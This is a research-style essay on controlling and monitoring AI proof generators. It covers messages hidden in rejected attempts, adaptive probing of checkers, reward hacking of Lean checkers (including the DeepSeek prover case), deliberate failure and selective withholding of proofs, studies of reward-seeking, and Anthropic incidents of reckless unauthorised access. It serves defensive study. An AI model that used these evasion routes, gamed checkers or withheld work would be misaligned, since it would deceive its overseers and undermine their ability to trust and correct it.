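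Stopping at the first success greatly limits how much information the generator can send through its rejected attempts. With a limit of *n* attempts, the process can end in only *n* + 1 ways, because the generator either succeeds on one of the *n* attempts or fails them all. Three attempts give four possible endings, or two bits. With three attempts at each of 20 tasks, the generator can send at most 40 bits this way, compared with 20 bits if it gets one attempt at each.

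The text of a rejected attempt can carry far more information because, unlike an accepted output, it doesn't have to meet the specification and can contain anything. A one-megabyte file holds eight million bits. The generator can also include a persuasive note to the engineer who reads the log to diagnose the failure. If another AI system summarises the failures, the note can contain instructions for that system. If the company later trains models on its logs, the text can influence those models too.

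The remedy is to show outsiders nothing until the task is over. A sealed system can let the generator make all 1,000 attempts in private and then, at a fixed time, release either an accepted output or the word "none". The failures, however many, add at most one bit to the information in the accepted output. The system must hide the text of the attempts, how many there were, how long each one took and the computing bill.

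### What the generator can learn

The generator usually sees the verdicts as well. If the checker is sound, no series of verdicts can help the generator get a bad output accepted. Verdicts become dangerous when the checker has an undiscovered error or relies on secret tests.

Security researchers call an attack *adaptive* if each attempt depends on the responses to earlier ones. For example, if a lock shows the position of the first wrong digit in a four-digit code, an attacker needs at most 40 attempts instead of 10,000.

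Machine-learning researchers call the same problem *adaptive overfitting* when it happens with test sets, the questions they hold back to measure how good a model is. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and every submission gets a score. Someone who changes one answer at a time and keeps only the changes that raise the score will have every answer right after about 1,000 submissions, without understanding any of the questions.

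AI models already do something similar. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests.

The risk of accepting a faulty proof depends on how many different responses the generator can receive. Suppose the generator has no information about errors in the checker, and any faulty proof it could write has a probability of at most *p* of being accepted. If it receives only "rejected" after each failed attempt and must stop at the first acceptance, it could write all its attempts in advance, because every new attempt follows the same response. With *k* attempts, the probability that the checker accepts a faulty proof is at most *k* × *p*. For ten attempts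 and a *p* of one in a billion, that is one in 100 million.

Now suppose each rejection comes with one of eight error messages. Each attempt can depend on all the messages before it, so the generator's plan can contain 1 + 8 + 64 + … + 8⁹ different attempts, or about 153 million. The generator will make only ten of them, but the messages determine which ten. The same reasoning now gives an upper limit of about 15%. This is a worst case, since nobody designs error messages to lead to bugs, but a real message can take far more than eight forms.

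Even without helpful messages, more attempts can get more false proofs past a checker, as Vamshi and Yang (2026) found in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* when they tested provers on 659 problems from a university mathematics competition. Their basic check compiled each proof and looked for steps left blank, but it missed blank steps in some proofs by one model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which they caught by listing the axioms each proof used. With 32 attempts per problem, the model passed the basic check on 13 problems, four of them with false proofs. With 128 attempts, it passed on 18, eight of them with false proofs. The extra attempts therefore produced one more genuine solution and four more false ones.

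Limiting the generator's attempts and the messages it receives protects only what the generator cannot examine. Lean's kernels are public, so they have to be sound. A user can also run a second checker once, at the end, that the generator has never seen. But a secret checker gets no public scrutiny, so it may contain more errors.

### What an honest generator needs

An honest generator uses the same feedback to correct its mistakes. *OProver* (2026) describes a prover that receives Lean's error messages word for word, because a targeted correction often depends on details such as names and types. For *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026), Wang, Chess and colleagues assembled 260,000 failed proofs with their error messages and corrections. Training on this data made models substantially better at repairing proofs.

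But terse verdicts may hinder an honest generator less than these results suggest. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) gave two fairly small models up to 64 attempts at difficult competition problems. In one condition, the model saw its recent failed proofs and Lean's error messages, and in the other it started afresh each time. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 44.5% of the time with the history and 62.8% without it, though with only 11 problems this difference could be due to chance. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the figures were 24.5% and 75.3%. Both models tended to copy their own failed proofs. When Qwen was shown a failed proof, the error messages helped, but not enough to make repair better than a fresh start.

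Vamshi and Yang's search method also withholds error messages from the model. It uses the number of passing proofs and a model's ratings to decide which plan to pursue. It solved 87.1% of a standard problem set with 256 attempts per problem, while an existing system that gives the model error messages solved 86.2% with 260.

These experiments involved short proofs. An agent writing a million-line proof would probably make little progress if a misplaced bracket got the proof rejected without explanation. However, the agent can get detailed messages from an ordinary copy of Lean, while the checker that makes the final decision only accepts or rejects the proof.

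### What training rewards

Limits on each task don't cover training, which is the largest source of feedback. AI companies train provers by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and making the kinds of attempts that pass more likely in future. The model keeps what it learns from these verdicts, even if every later task starts with a fresh copy.

If the checker has an error, training can unintentionally teach the model to exploit it. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw their model's pass rate rise sharply around the 80th step of training. Their checks covered Lean's syntax and the target theorem, but the model could edit the definitions and commands around the theorem. By step 100, 97.6% of its proofs passed these checks, but only 27.9% passed a stricter one. The researchers repaired the checks and resumed training from step 80. After 16 more steps, 48.7%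 of the proofs passed the stricter check.

This gets worse as the checker gets weaker. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, trained provers partly on the verdicts of neural networks that predict whether Lean will accept a proof. In the best arrangement, where two networks had to agree, the share of invalid proofs they accepted rose from 17.8% to 28.9% during training. With a weaker network the share reached 74.1%, and with the weakest it reached 99.6%. Coding agents learn similar tricks. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in one early run, 42.84% of the rewarded attempts on one set of tasks had exploited reference solutions that the developers had left accessible.

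GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion among Lean users, points out that such training gives models an incentive to break the checker, and that nobody gets a warning when they succeed. One suggested defence is to include *canaries*, statements known to be false, among the training problems. If a proof of a canary passes, the checker has an error. If 1% of the problems are canaries and a model uses an exploit on 300 problems, whether or not the statements are true, the chance that it uses it on at least one canary is about 95%. But a model might recognise obviously false statements and skip them. Developers who discard every model caught this way could also end up with one that has learned to avoid canaries.

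### Learning to please the grader

Training on verdicts might also change what a model aims at, even if the checker never makes a mistake. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores its outputs. While the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. The researchers therefore made the two conflict:

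1. They generated documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the job.
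4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify a report, gave a similar result.

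The researchers also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four successive versions of o3, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or leadership, while their choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little. The method also gave the expected result on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one of these style choices, that model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

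The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed more than the models' beliefs.

None of these experiments involved a proof checker, so they do not show that a model trained on Lean's verdicts will search for bugs in Lean. Writing valid proofs may be the easiest way to get past a good checker. But the study gives people a reason not to infer from thousands of accepted proofs that a model shares their intentions, since it may behave quite differently when the checker has an error or the specification is loose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that even with a perfect grader, a model could go wrong in situations where nothing grades it. Writing specifications, which no checker can fully grade, is one such situation.

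*Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If real training works the same way, a generator trained only on proofs would be less likely to seek reward than the general-purpose models ARIA expects to use.

### Failing on purpose

Completeness promises only that every good output has a certificate, and the generator may keep that certificate to itself.

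A generator can steer people's choices by selecting which problems to solve. Suppose a company asks for safety proofs for two control systems, and both are in fact safe. If the generator proves only one of them safe, the company will probably install that one. With 20 problems it can solve, the generator can choose among about a million combinations of problems to solve and leave unsolved. No checker will detect this, because every proof it receives is valid.

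People may also draw a false conclusion from a failure, such as assuming that a computer network is secure because a generator reported no way to break into it. They should ask for a certificate, either an attack that works or a proof that none exists, and treat the answer as unknown if the generator provides neither.

When a policy controls a physical system, the fallback takes over after each failure. The adversary that Zhou and colleagues built against their battery controller forced a takeover at every step. A hostile generator could also time its failures, working well for months and then failing during a storm. If the fallback is safe from every state in which it may have to take over, deliberate failure cannot make the system unsafe. The loss is then at most the difference in performance between the generator and the fallback. If a pumping station costs £80 a day to run under the generator's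 policy and £100 under the fallback, a full day of deliberate failure costs an extra £20.

The most direct defence is to add a second generator, because only one of the two has to produce the proof. The second should be a different model, since copies of the same model might all withhold the same proof.

### What the restrictions cost

| Restriction | What it limits | What an honest generator loses |
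|---|---|---|
| Attempt limit | Messages sent through failures, and guesses at hidden tests | Solutions that it would have found later |
| Fixed response time | Messages sent through timing | Valid proofs that take too long to check, and early answers to easy questions |
| Terse verdicts | What the generator learns about the checker | Help with correcting mistakes |
| Sealed logs | What outsiders learn | Advice from people who could have seen what went wrong |
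| Fresh generator for each task | What the generator carries over from earlier tasks | Methods and partial results from those tasks |

Attempt limits hurt most on hard problems. On the standard set, Vamshi and Yang's method solved 84.2% of problems with 32 attempts each and 87.1% with 256, a small gain for eight times as many attempts. On the university competition problems, four times as many attempts raised the number solved from 26 to 36. An honest generator with its own copy of the checker can avoid most of this loss by testing its attempts privately and submitting only the best one.

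A fixed response time has to be long, because a checker that runs out of time can miss valid proofs. Milikic and colleagues allowed 60 seconds to check each proof during training, then rechecked 870 that had timed out. Given ten minutes each, the checker reached a verdict on 797, of which 58.1% were valid. With a 13-second limit, the prover they trained solved 59.8% of test problems at the first attempt instead of 62.4%.

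Li and Li's results suggest that starting afresh has little downside on short problems. It would severely hamper a project like the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which agents built on about 30,000 smaller theorems. A fresh generator could receive only the theorems the checker has already accepted, although their wording might still contain messages from earlier generators.

None of these restrictions prevents a generator from failing deliberately. Short time limits, few attempts and terse verdicts also make deliberate failures harder to notice, because they cause honest generators to fail more often.

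## Is a rejected proposal evidence of misalignment?

An ordinary rejection is very weak evidence of misalignment because honest generators, meaning those that try to do what their developers intended, also fail very often. A rejection is strong evidence only if misaligned generators receive that kind of rejection much more often than honest ones do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, quantifies how much this difference matters.

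The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a million generators each submit one proposal, and 10,000 of the generators, or 1%, are misaligned. The checker rejects 60% of the proposals from misaligned generators and 50% of those from honest ones, which makes 6,000 and 495,000 rejections respectively. A rejection therefore raises the probability that a generator is misaligned from 1% to only about 1.2%.

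Now suppose that 5% of misaligned generators submit a proof built around a flaw in the checker, and that 0.01% of honest ones do so by accident. People can catch such a proof if a second checker without the flaw rejects it. They would catch 500 such proofs from misaligned generators and 99 from honest ones, so the probability that a generator caught this way is misaligned is about 83%.

The same results follow from a short formula:

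odds afterwards = odds before × (rate among misaligned generators ÷ rate among honest ones).

The odds start at 1 to 99. An ordinary rejection multiplies them by 60/50, or 1.2, while the use of a flaw multiplies them by 5/0.01, or 500. The second result depends heavily on the honest rate:

| Honest generators that submit such a proof | Odds multiplied by | Probability of misalignment afterwards |
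|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 5,000 | 98% |
| 0.01% | 500 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 34% |
| 1% | 5 | 5% |
| 5% | 1 | 1% |

Estimating such a small rate takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.01%, people would have to examine about 30,000 proofs by honest generators and find none that used a flaw. They would also have to know that those generators were honest, which is what they are trying to find out.

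### How often honest generators fail

*Eureka* (2026) explains that rejections are a normal part of how AI systems write proofs. These systems usually fail to solve the hardest problems. In May 2026, Google DeepMind published results for AlphaProof Nexus, a system that works on open problems by itself for hours or days. It resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, according to Aarhus University, where one of the paper's co-authors works. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that it also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences. Its failures on the rest are not a sign of bad intentions, because mathematicians had not solved these problems either.

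Failure rates on competition problems have fallen quickly. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that the largest model from the company DeepSeek solved 49 of the 658 university competition problems in PutnamBench. Eight months later, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page gave a score of 637 out of 672 on a later version.

| System | Problems | Share it failed to solve |
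|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, April 2025 | Mostly school competition problems, one attempt each | 38% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, April 2025 | The same problems, 8,192 attempts each | 11% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, April 2025 | PutnamBench, 1,024 attempts each | 93% |
| Aleph, December 2025 | PutnamBench | 5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | Open conjectures about number sequences | 91% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | Open Erdős problems | 97% |

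These rates are per problem, so they leave out most of the rejections. If a model solves a problem on its 500th attempt, the problem counts as solved even though the checker rejected 499 proposals.

Some failures have little to do with the mathematics. In *h1* (2026), every attempt at one Erdős problem ran into Lean's time limits. Published ratios are also easy to misread. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating the 13 successes in an AI search through 700 Erdős conjectures as a success rate for proofs. Some of the successes were solutions already in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

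### Adding up many submissions

Someone who sees hundreds of submissions can combine the evidence. Suppose a generator fails at 300 of 500 tasks. With the illustrative rates, each failure multiplies the odds of misalignment by 1.2, and each success multiplies them by 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). Together, the 500 results multiply the odds by about 23,600, which raises the probability of misalignment from 1% to 99.6%.

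This near-certainty depends heavily on the failure rate assumed for honest generators. If they would fail at 55% of these tasks instead of 50%, the same record gives a probability of only 11%. If they would fail at 60%, the probability stays at 1%. A slightly harder batch of tasks can therefore make an honest generator look misaligned, and the failure rates in the table differ by far more than five or ten percentage points.

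The calculation also treats every failure as independent. If a thousand attempts at one theorem all exceed the same time limit, the failures have one cause, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence. It is safer to give the same tasks to other generators of similar ability and compare the results. Even then, generators with similar training could share the same fault.

### When most alarms are false

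Use of a checker flaw may be strong evidence, but people still have to detect it among a great many harmless submissions. Security engineers have long faced this difficulty. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that records 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins. Even an alarm that catches every break-in is wrong most of the time unless it almost never reacts to harmless events:

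- If it reacts to one harmless event in 100,000, it gives about one false alarm a day and two true ones, so 66% of the alarms are true.
- If it reacts to one in 1,000, it gives about 100 false alarms a day and two true ones, so only 2% are true.

Catching fewer break-ins has less effect on the share of warnings that are true. If the first alarm caught only 70% of break-ins, 58% of its warnings would still be true. Axelsson worried mainly about the person who has to respond. Studies of factories and power stations suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

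AI companies now search much larger collections. In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of model runs for signs that a model had reached the internet during a test. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The review found only the four serious incidents the company already knew about. That is roughly one for every 2.3 million flagged records, so a person reading them all would have stopped paying attention long before finding one.

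### Four kinds of rejection

A log that records only "rejected" mixes events with very different values as evidence. Sorting them removes most of the false alarms.

| What went wrong | Innocent explanation | What would make it more suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is incomplete | The problem is too hard, or the checker ran out of time | The generator solves equally hard problems except where failure would suit it |
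| The generator misread the task | The request was ambiguous | Its misreadings always make the task easier |
| The generator altered the statement | It was repairing an obvious error | It did not mention the change |
| The proof uses a flaw in the checker | An accident, or a habit from training | The proof contains steps that serve only to trigger the flaw |

The first two kinds are so common among honest generators that a single case is almost no evidence of misalignment. An altered statement is more ambiguous. A generator asked to prove the faulty Lean version of Fermat's theorem, which allows zeros, might helpfully require the numbers to be positive and disclose the change. If it added a condition that made the theorem trivial and didn't disclose it, people would have good reason to investigate.

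AlphaProof Nexus prevents such alterations by marking which parts of a file the AI may edit, as *h1* describes.

Sometimes a rejection is the fault of whoever wrote the problem. *ProofGate*, an audit tool for Lean provers, tests separately whether a proof is genuine, whether its statement matches the intended problem, and whether the problem's assumptions contradict each other. A proof that exploits such a contradiction may look like a trick, but it is valid, and an honest generator could easily find it.

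### The DeepSeek prover

The best-documented case of a prover getting proofs accepted through a flaw in Lean, without being asked to, involves a DeepSeek model. Ren and colleagues reported that their 7-billion-parameter model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that their larger model had not. They described this under the heading "Skill Discovery" and noted that the smaller model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number.

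Within a day, Lean users noticed that two proofs printed in the paper were incomplete. Both used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a way to finish a step. When it finds none, it leaves a blank, and Lean should print a warning. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, found that Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, could omit this warning when the proof also contained a certain error about types, which `Cardinal.toNat` could cause. Lean then reported neither problem and silently dropped the theorem, so the kernel never checked it. A Lean developer called this a user-interface bug, since no later proof could use the missing theorem.

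DeepSeek's check apparently relied on Lean's messages, so a proof passed if Lean reported no problem. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explained that asking Lean for a theorem's axioms would have caught the false proofs by showing that the theorem did not exist. Running the kernel again on the compiled file would not have helped, because the file contained no faulty theorem to reject.

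People identified three false proofs, two for PutnamBench and one among the 439 that DeepSeek had published for the school competition problems. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread that Jiang (2025) started, they disagreed about what the model had done. Zhu first thought that the two ingredients had come together by coincidence. After seeing that the small model used `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue", he came to suspect that it had discovered and exploited the bug. Another user suggested that `apply?` might have been the model's only way past a step it could not prove.

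Rute thought the step might have looked like legitimate reasoning to the model, and pointed out that nobody had seen the model's reasoning. The model may not have written out any reasoning for the two PutnamBench proofs, because Ren and colleagues obtained the small model's extra solutions in a mode that writes proofs without explicit reasoning.

The training process can explain the behaviour without any intention to cheat. In each round, DeepSeek's large model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems and received a reward for every proof that passed, and the small model went through the same kind of training. If one of those 8,192 attempts passes by accident because of a flaw in the checker, training makes similar attempts more likely. The honest rate for a prover trained with a flawed checker may therefore be 1% or more rather than 0.01%, and at 1% the illustrative calculation gives a probability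 of only 5%. The same small model later produced the false proofs in Vamshi and Yang's tests, so its mistakes were not confined to three unlucky cases.

The false proof for the school problem also looks more like confusion than deliberate cheating. In GasStationManager's discussion about safer training, Zhu noted that the proof divides whole numbers where it should divide real numbers. Its exponent 1/*m* therefore becomes 0 whenever *m* is greater than 1, which makes the unproved step false as written. But even if the model did not intend to cheat, its training had taught it something its developers did not want, and they had to repair the check either way.

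### Has any agent looked for a flaw by itself?

Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky. He develops Lean's checkers, so he is well placed to hear of such cases. The DeepSeek prover is an exception only if a habit learned in training counts as trying to exploit a bug.

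His observation is evidence that *detected* exploits are rare, from both honest and misaligned generators. It can't show how many exploits went unnoticed, and he doesn't say how many submissions he had looked at.

The calculation with two kinds of generator did not include the possibility that a person asked for the exploit. If one honest generator in 1,000 receives such a request and complies, the rate at which honest generators submit exploits is at least 0.1%, and the probability of misalignment after a caught exploit falls from 83% to about a third. Investigators therefore need to see the generator's instructions before they draw any conclusion from its proof.

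### Recklessness and concealment

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents shows how hard it is to establish why a model did something harmful. In each incident, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems during a cybersecurity test. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

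In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. The investigators tested its stated belief in several ways:

- They showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only about 1% of its actions.
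- They reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model admitted more often that it might cause harm, but carried on about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated unambiguously that the target was real.
- They asked it whether it might be causing real harm. It acknowledged this 13% of the time, but 27% of the time if they described the question as private.

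Anthropic identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It found no attempt to conceal the actions and no goal beyond the assigned task. The answers to the private question do suggest that the model was somewhat less candid with its operators, though Anthropic describes the effect as small.

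The same distinction applies to proofs. A reckless generator might use a checker flaw to finish its task and leave the suspicious step in plain view, while a concealing one would disguise it. Repairing the checker and giving clearer instructions may be enough to correct recklessness, though Anthropic's results suggest that instructions become less effective after a few turns. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came right before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Concealment is worse because it casts doubt on everything else the generator has told its users.

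A generator's explanation can mislead reviewers even without deliberate deception. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Reviewers of a suspicious proof should therefore assess the proof before they read the generator's account of it.

### Why the evidence loses its value

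Suspicious submissions are useful evidence only as long as misaligned generators keep making them. If developers penalise a generator in training every time they catch it using a flaw, it may learn not to use flaws, or it may learn to use only flaws they can't detect. In the second case, the rate at which developers catch misaligned generators might fall from 5% to 0.01%, the same as for honest ones. Neither a catch nor a clean record would then be evidence of whether a generator is misaligned.

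Punishing generators for ordinary rejections would also teach them to attempt only problems they were very likely to solve. There would then be no data for comparing failure rates on hard tasks, and many useful proofs would never be found.

A capable misaligned generator may submit only honest work. It can test proofs privately on the public kernels, and a long series of valid proofs may persuade people to give it more important tasks. If every misaligned generator used a flaw in 5% of its submissions, 100 clean submissions would reduce the probability of misalignment from 1% to about 0.006%. But if half of the misaligned generators wait for a task that matters to them before using a flaw, no number of clean submissions on lesser tasks can reduce the probability below about 0.5%.

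A hostile generator might also submit many strange but harmless proofs to make the people who respond to alarms less alert. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

Developers can preserve some of the evidence by keeping certain tests out of training. Anthropic measured biased reasoning with an evaluation it had not used in training and found that the rate had generally fallen in its newer models. This is better evidence of improvement than a lower score on a test the models had trained on, but the evaluation would also become less informative if developers kept using its scores to choose models.

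### Choosing a response

The right response depends on the probability of misalignment and on what the response costs if the generator is honest.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Storage, and care with text that may contain messages | Every submission |
| Investigate | Hours or days of expert time | Use of a flaw, or an unreported change to a statement |
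| Suspend | The difference between the generator and its fallback | When the generator could do serious harm during the investigation |
| Retrain | Computing, possible loss of useful abilities, and loss of evidence | After finding the cause |

In the example with a million generators, spending one hour on each of the 501,000 rejections would take about 250 working years, and nearly 99% of that time would go to honest generators. Spending ten hours on each of the 599 proofs that use a flaw would take about three working years and would identify 500 misaligned generators. The other 9,500 misaligned generators would remain undetected, so the investigation can't replace the checker.

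AI reviewers could save effort, but they also raise false alarms. In May 2025, GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's false proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 without access to Lean. Both models found the faulty line, but they also judged a valid proof of another theorem to be invalid. Newer models may do much better, but anyone relying on their warnings needs to measure first how often they reject valid proofs.

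Suspension is cheap when a good fallback exists. The pumping station costs £20 a day more to run under its fallback, so a week's suspension costs £140, which is worth paying even for a small chance of preventing a flood. Suspension costs much more at a company whose engineers all depend on one coding agent.

Retraining should usually come last. If developers retrain a model before they understand what happened, they may teach it to hide the behaviour, and they can no longer study the original unless they kept a copy. Even a long investigation may not reveal what to change, as Anthropic found when it looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning in its training. Repairing the checker, by contrast, is right whether or not the generator is misaligned.

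### What an investigation needs

An investigator has to be able to repeat the events and change one thing at a time. For a proof, that requires:

- the exact task, statement and proposal, including any files the generator changed
- every checker's name, version, settings, verdict and messages
- the generator's version and instructions, its reasoning if it wrote any, and everything it could read
- its other attempts at the task, in order, including those it didn't submit
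- a saved copy of the model.

The false Collatz proof passed an outdated checker and may have drawn on a published bug report, which shows why the checker's version and the text available to the model matter. With a saved copy of the DeepSeek prover, investigators could test how often it uses the same trick when writing for a version of Lean in which the trick fails. They could also compare copies from different stages of training to see whether the trick became more common as the model earned rewards for it.

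The records also have to be trustworthy. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that anyone relying on an AI's output should first record a cryptographic commitment to the request, specification, output, proof, checker version and time in an append-only ledger. The commitment hides these contents until an audit, when it reveals whether anyone has altered them. The commitment doesn't establish that the original inputs were genuine or that the specification was right.

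Their design covers outputs that people act on, so investigating rejected proposals would require entries for them too. The generator must not be able to write or delete the entries. Investigators should also read rejected text in isolation, since it can carry messages.
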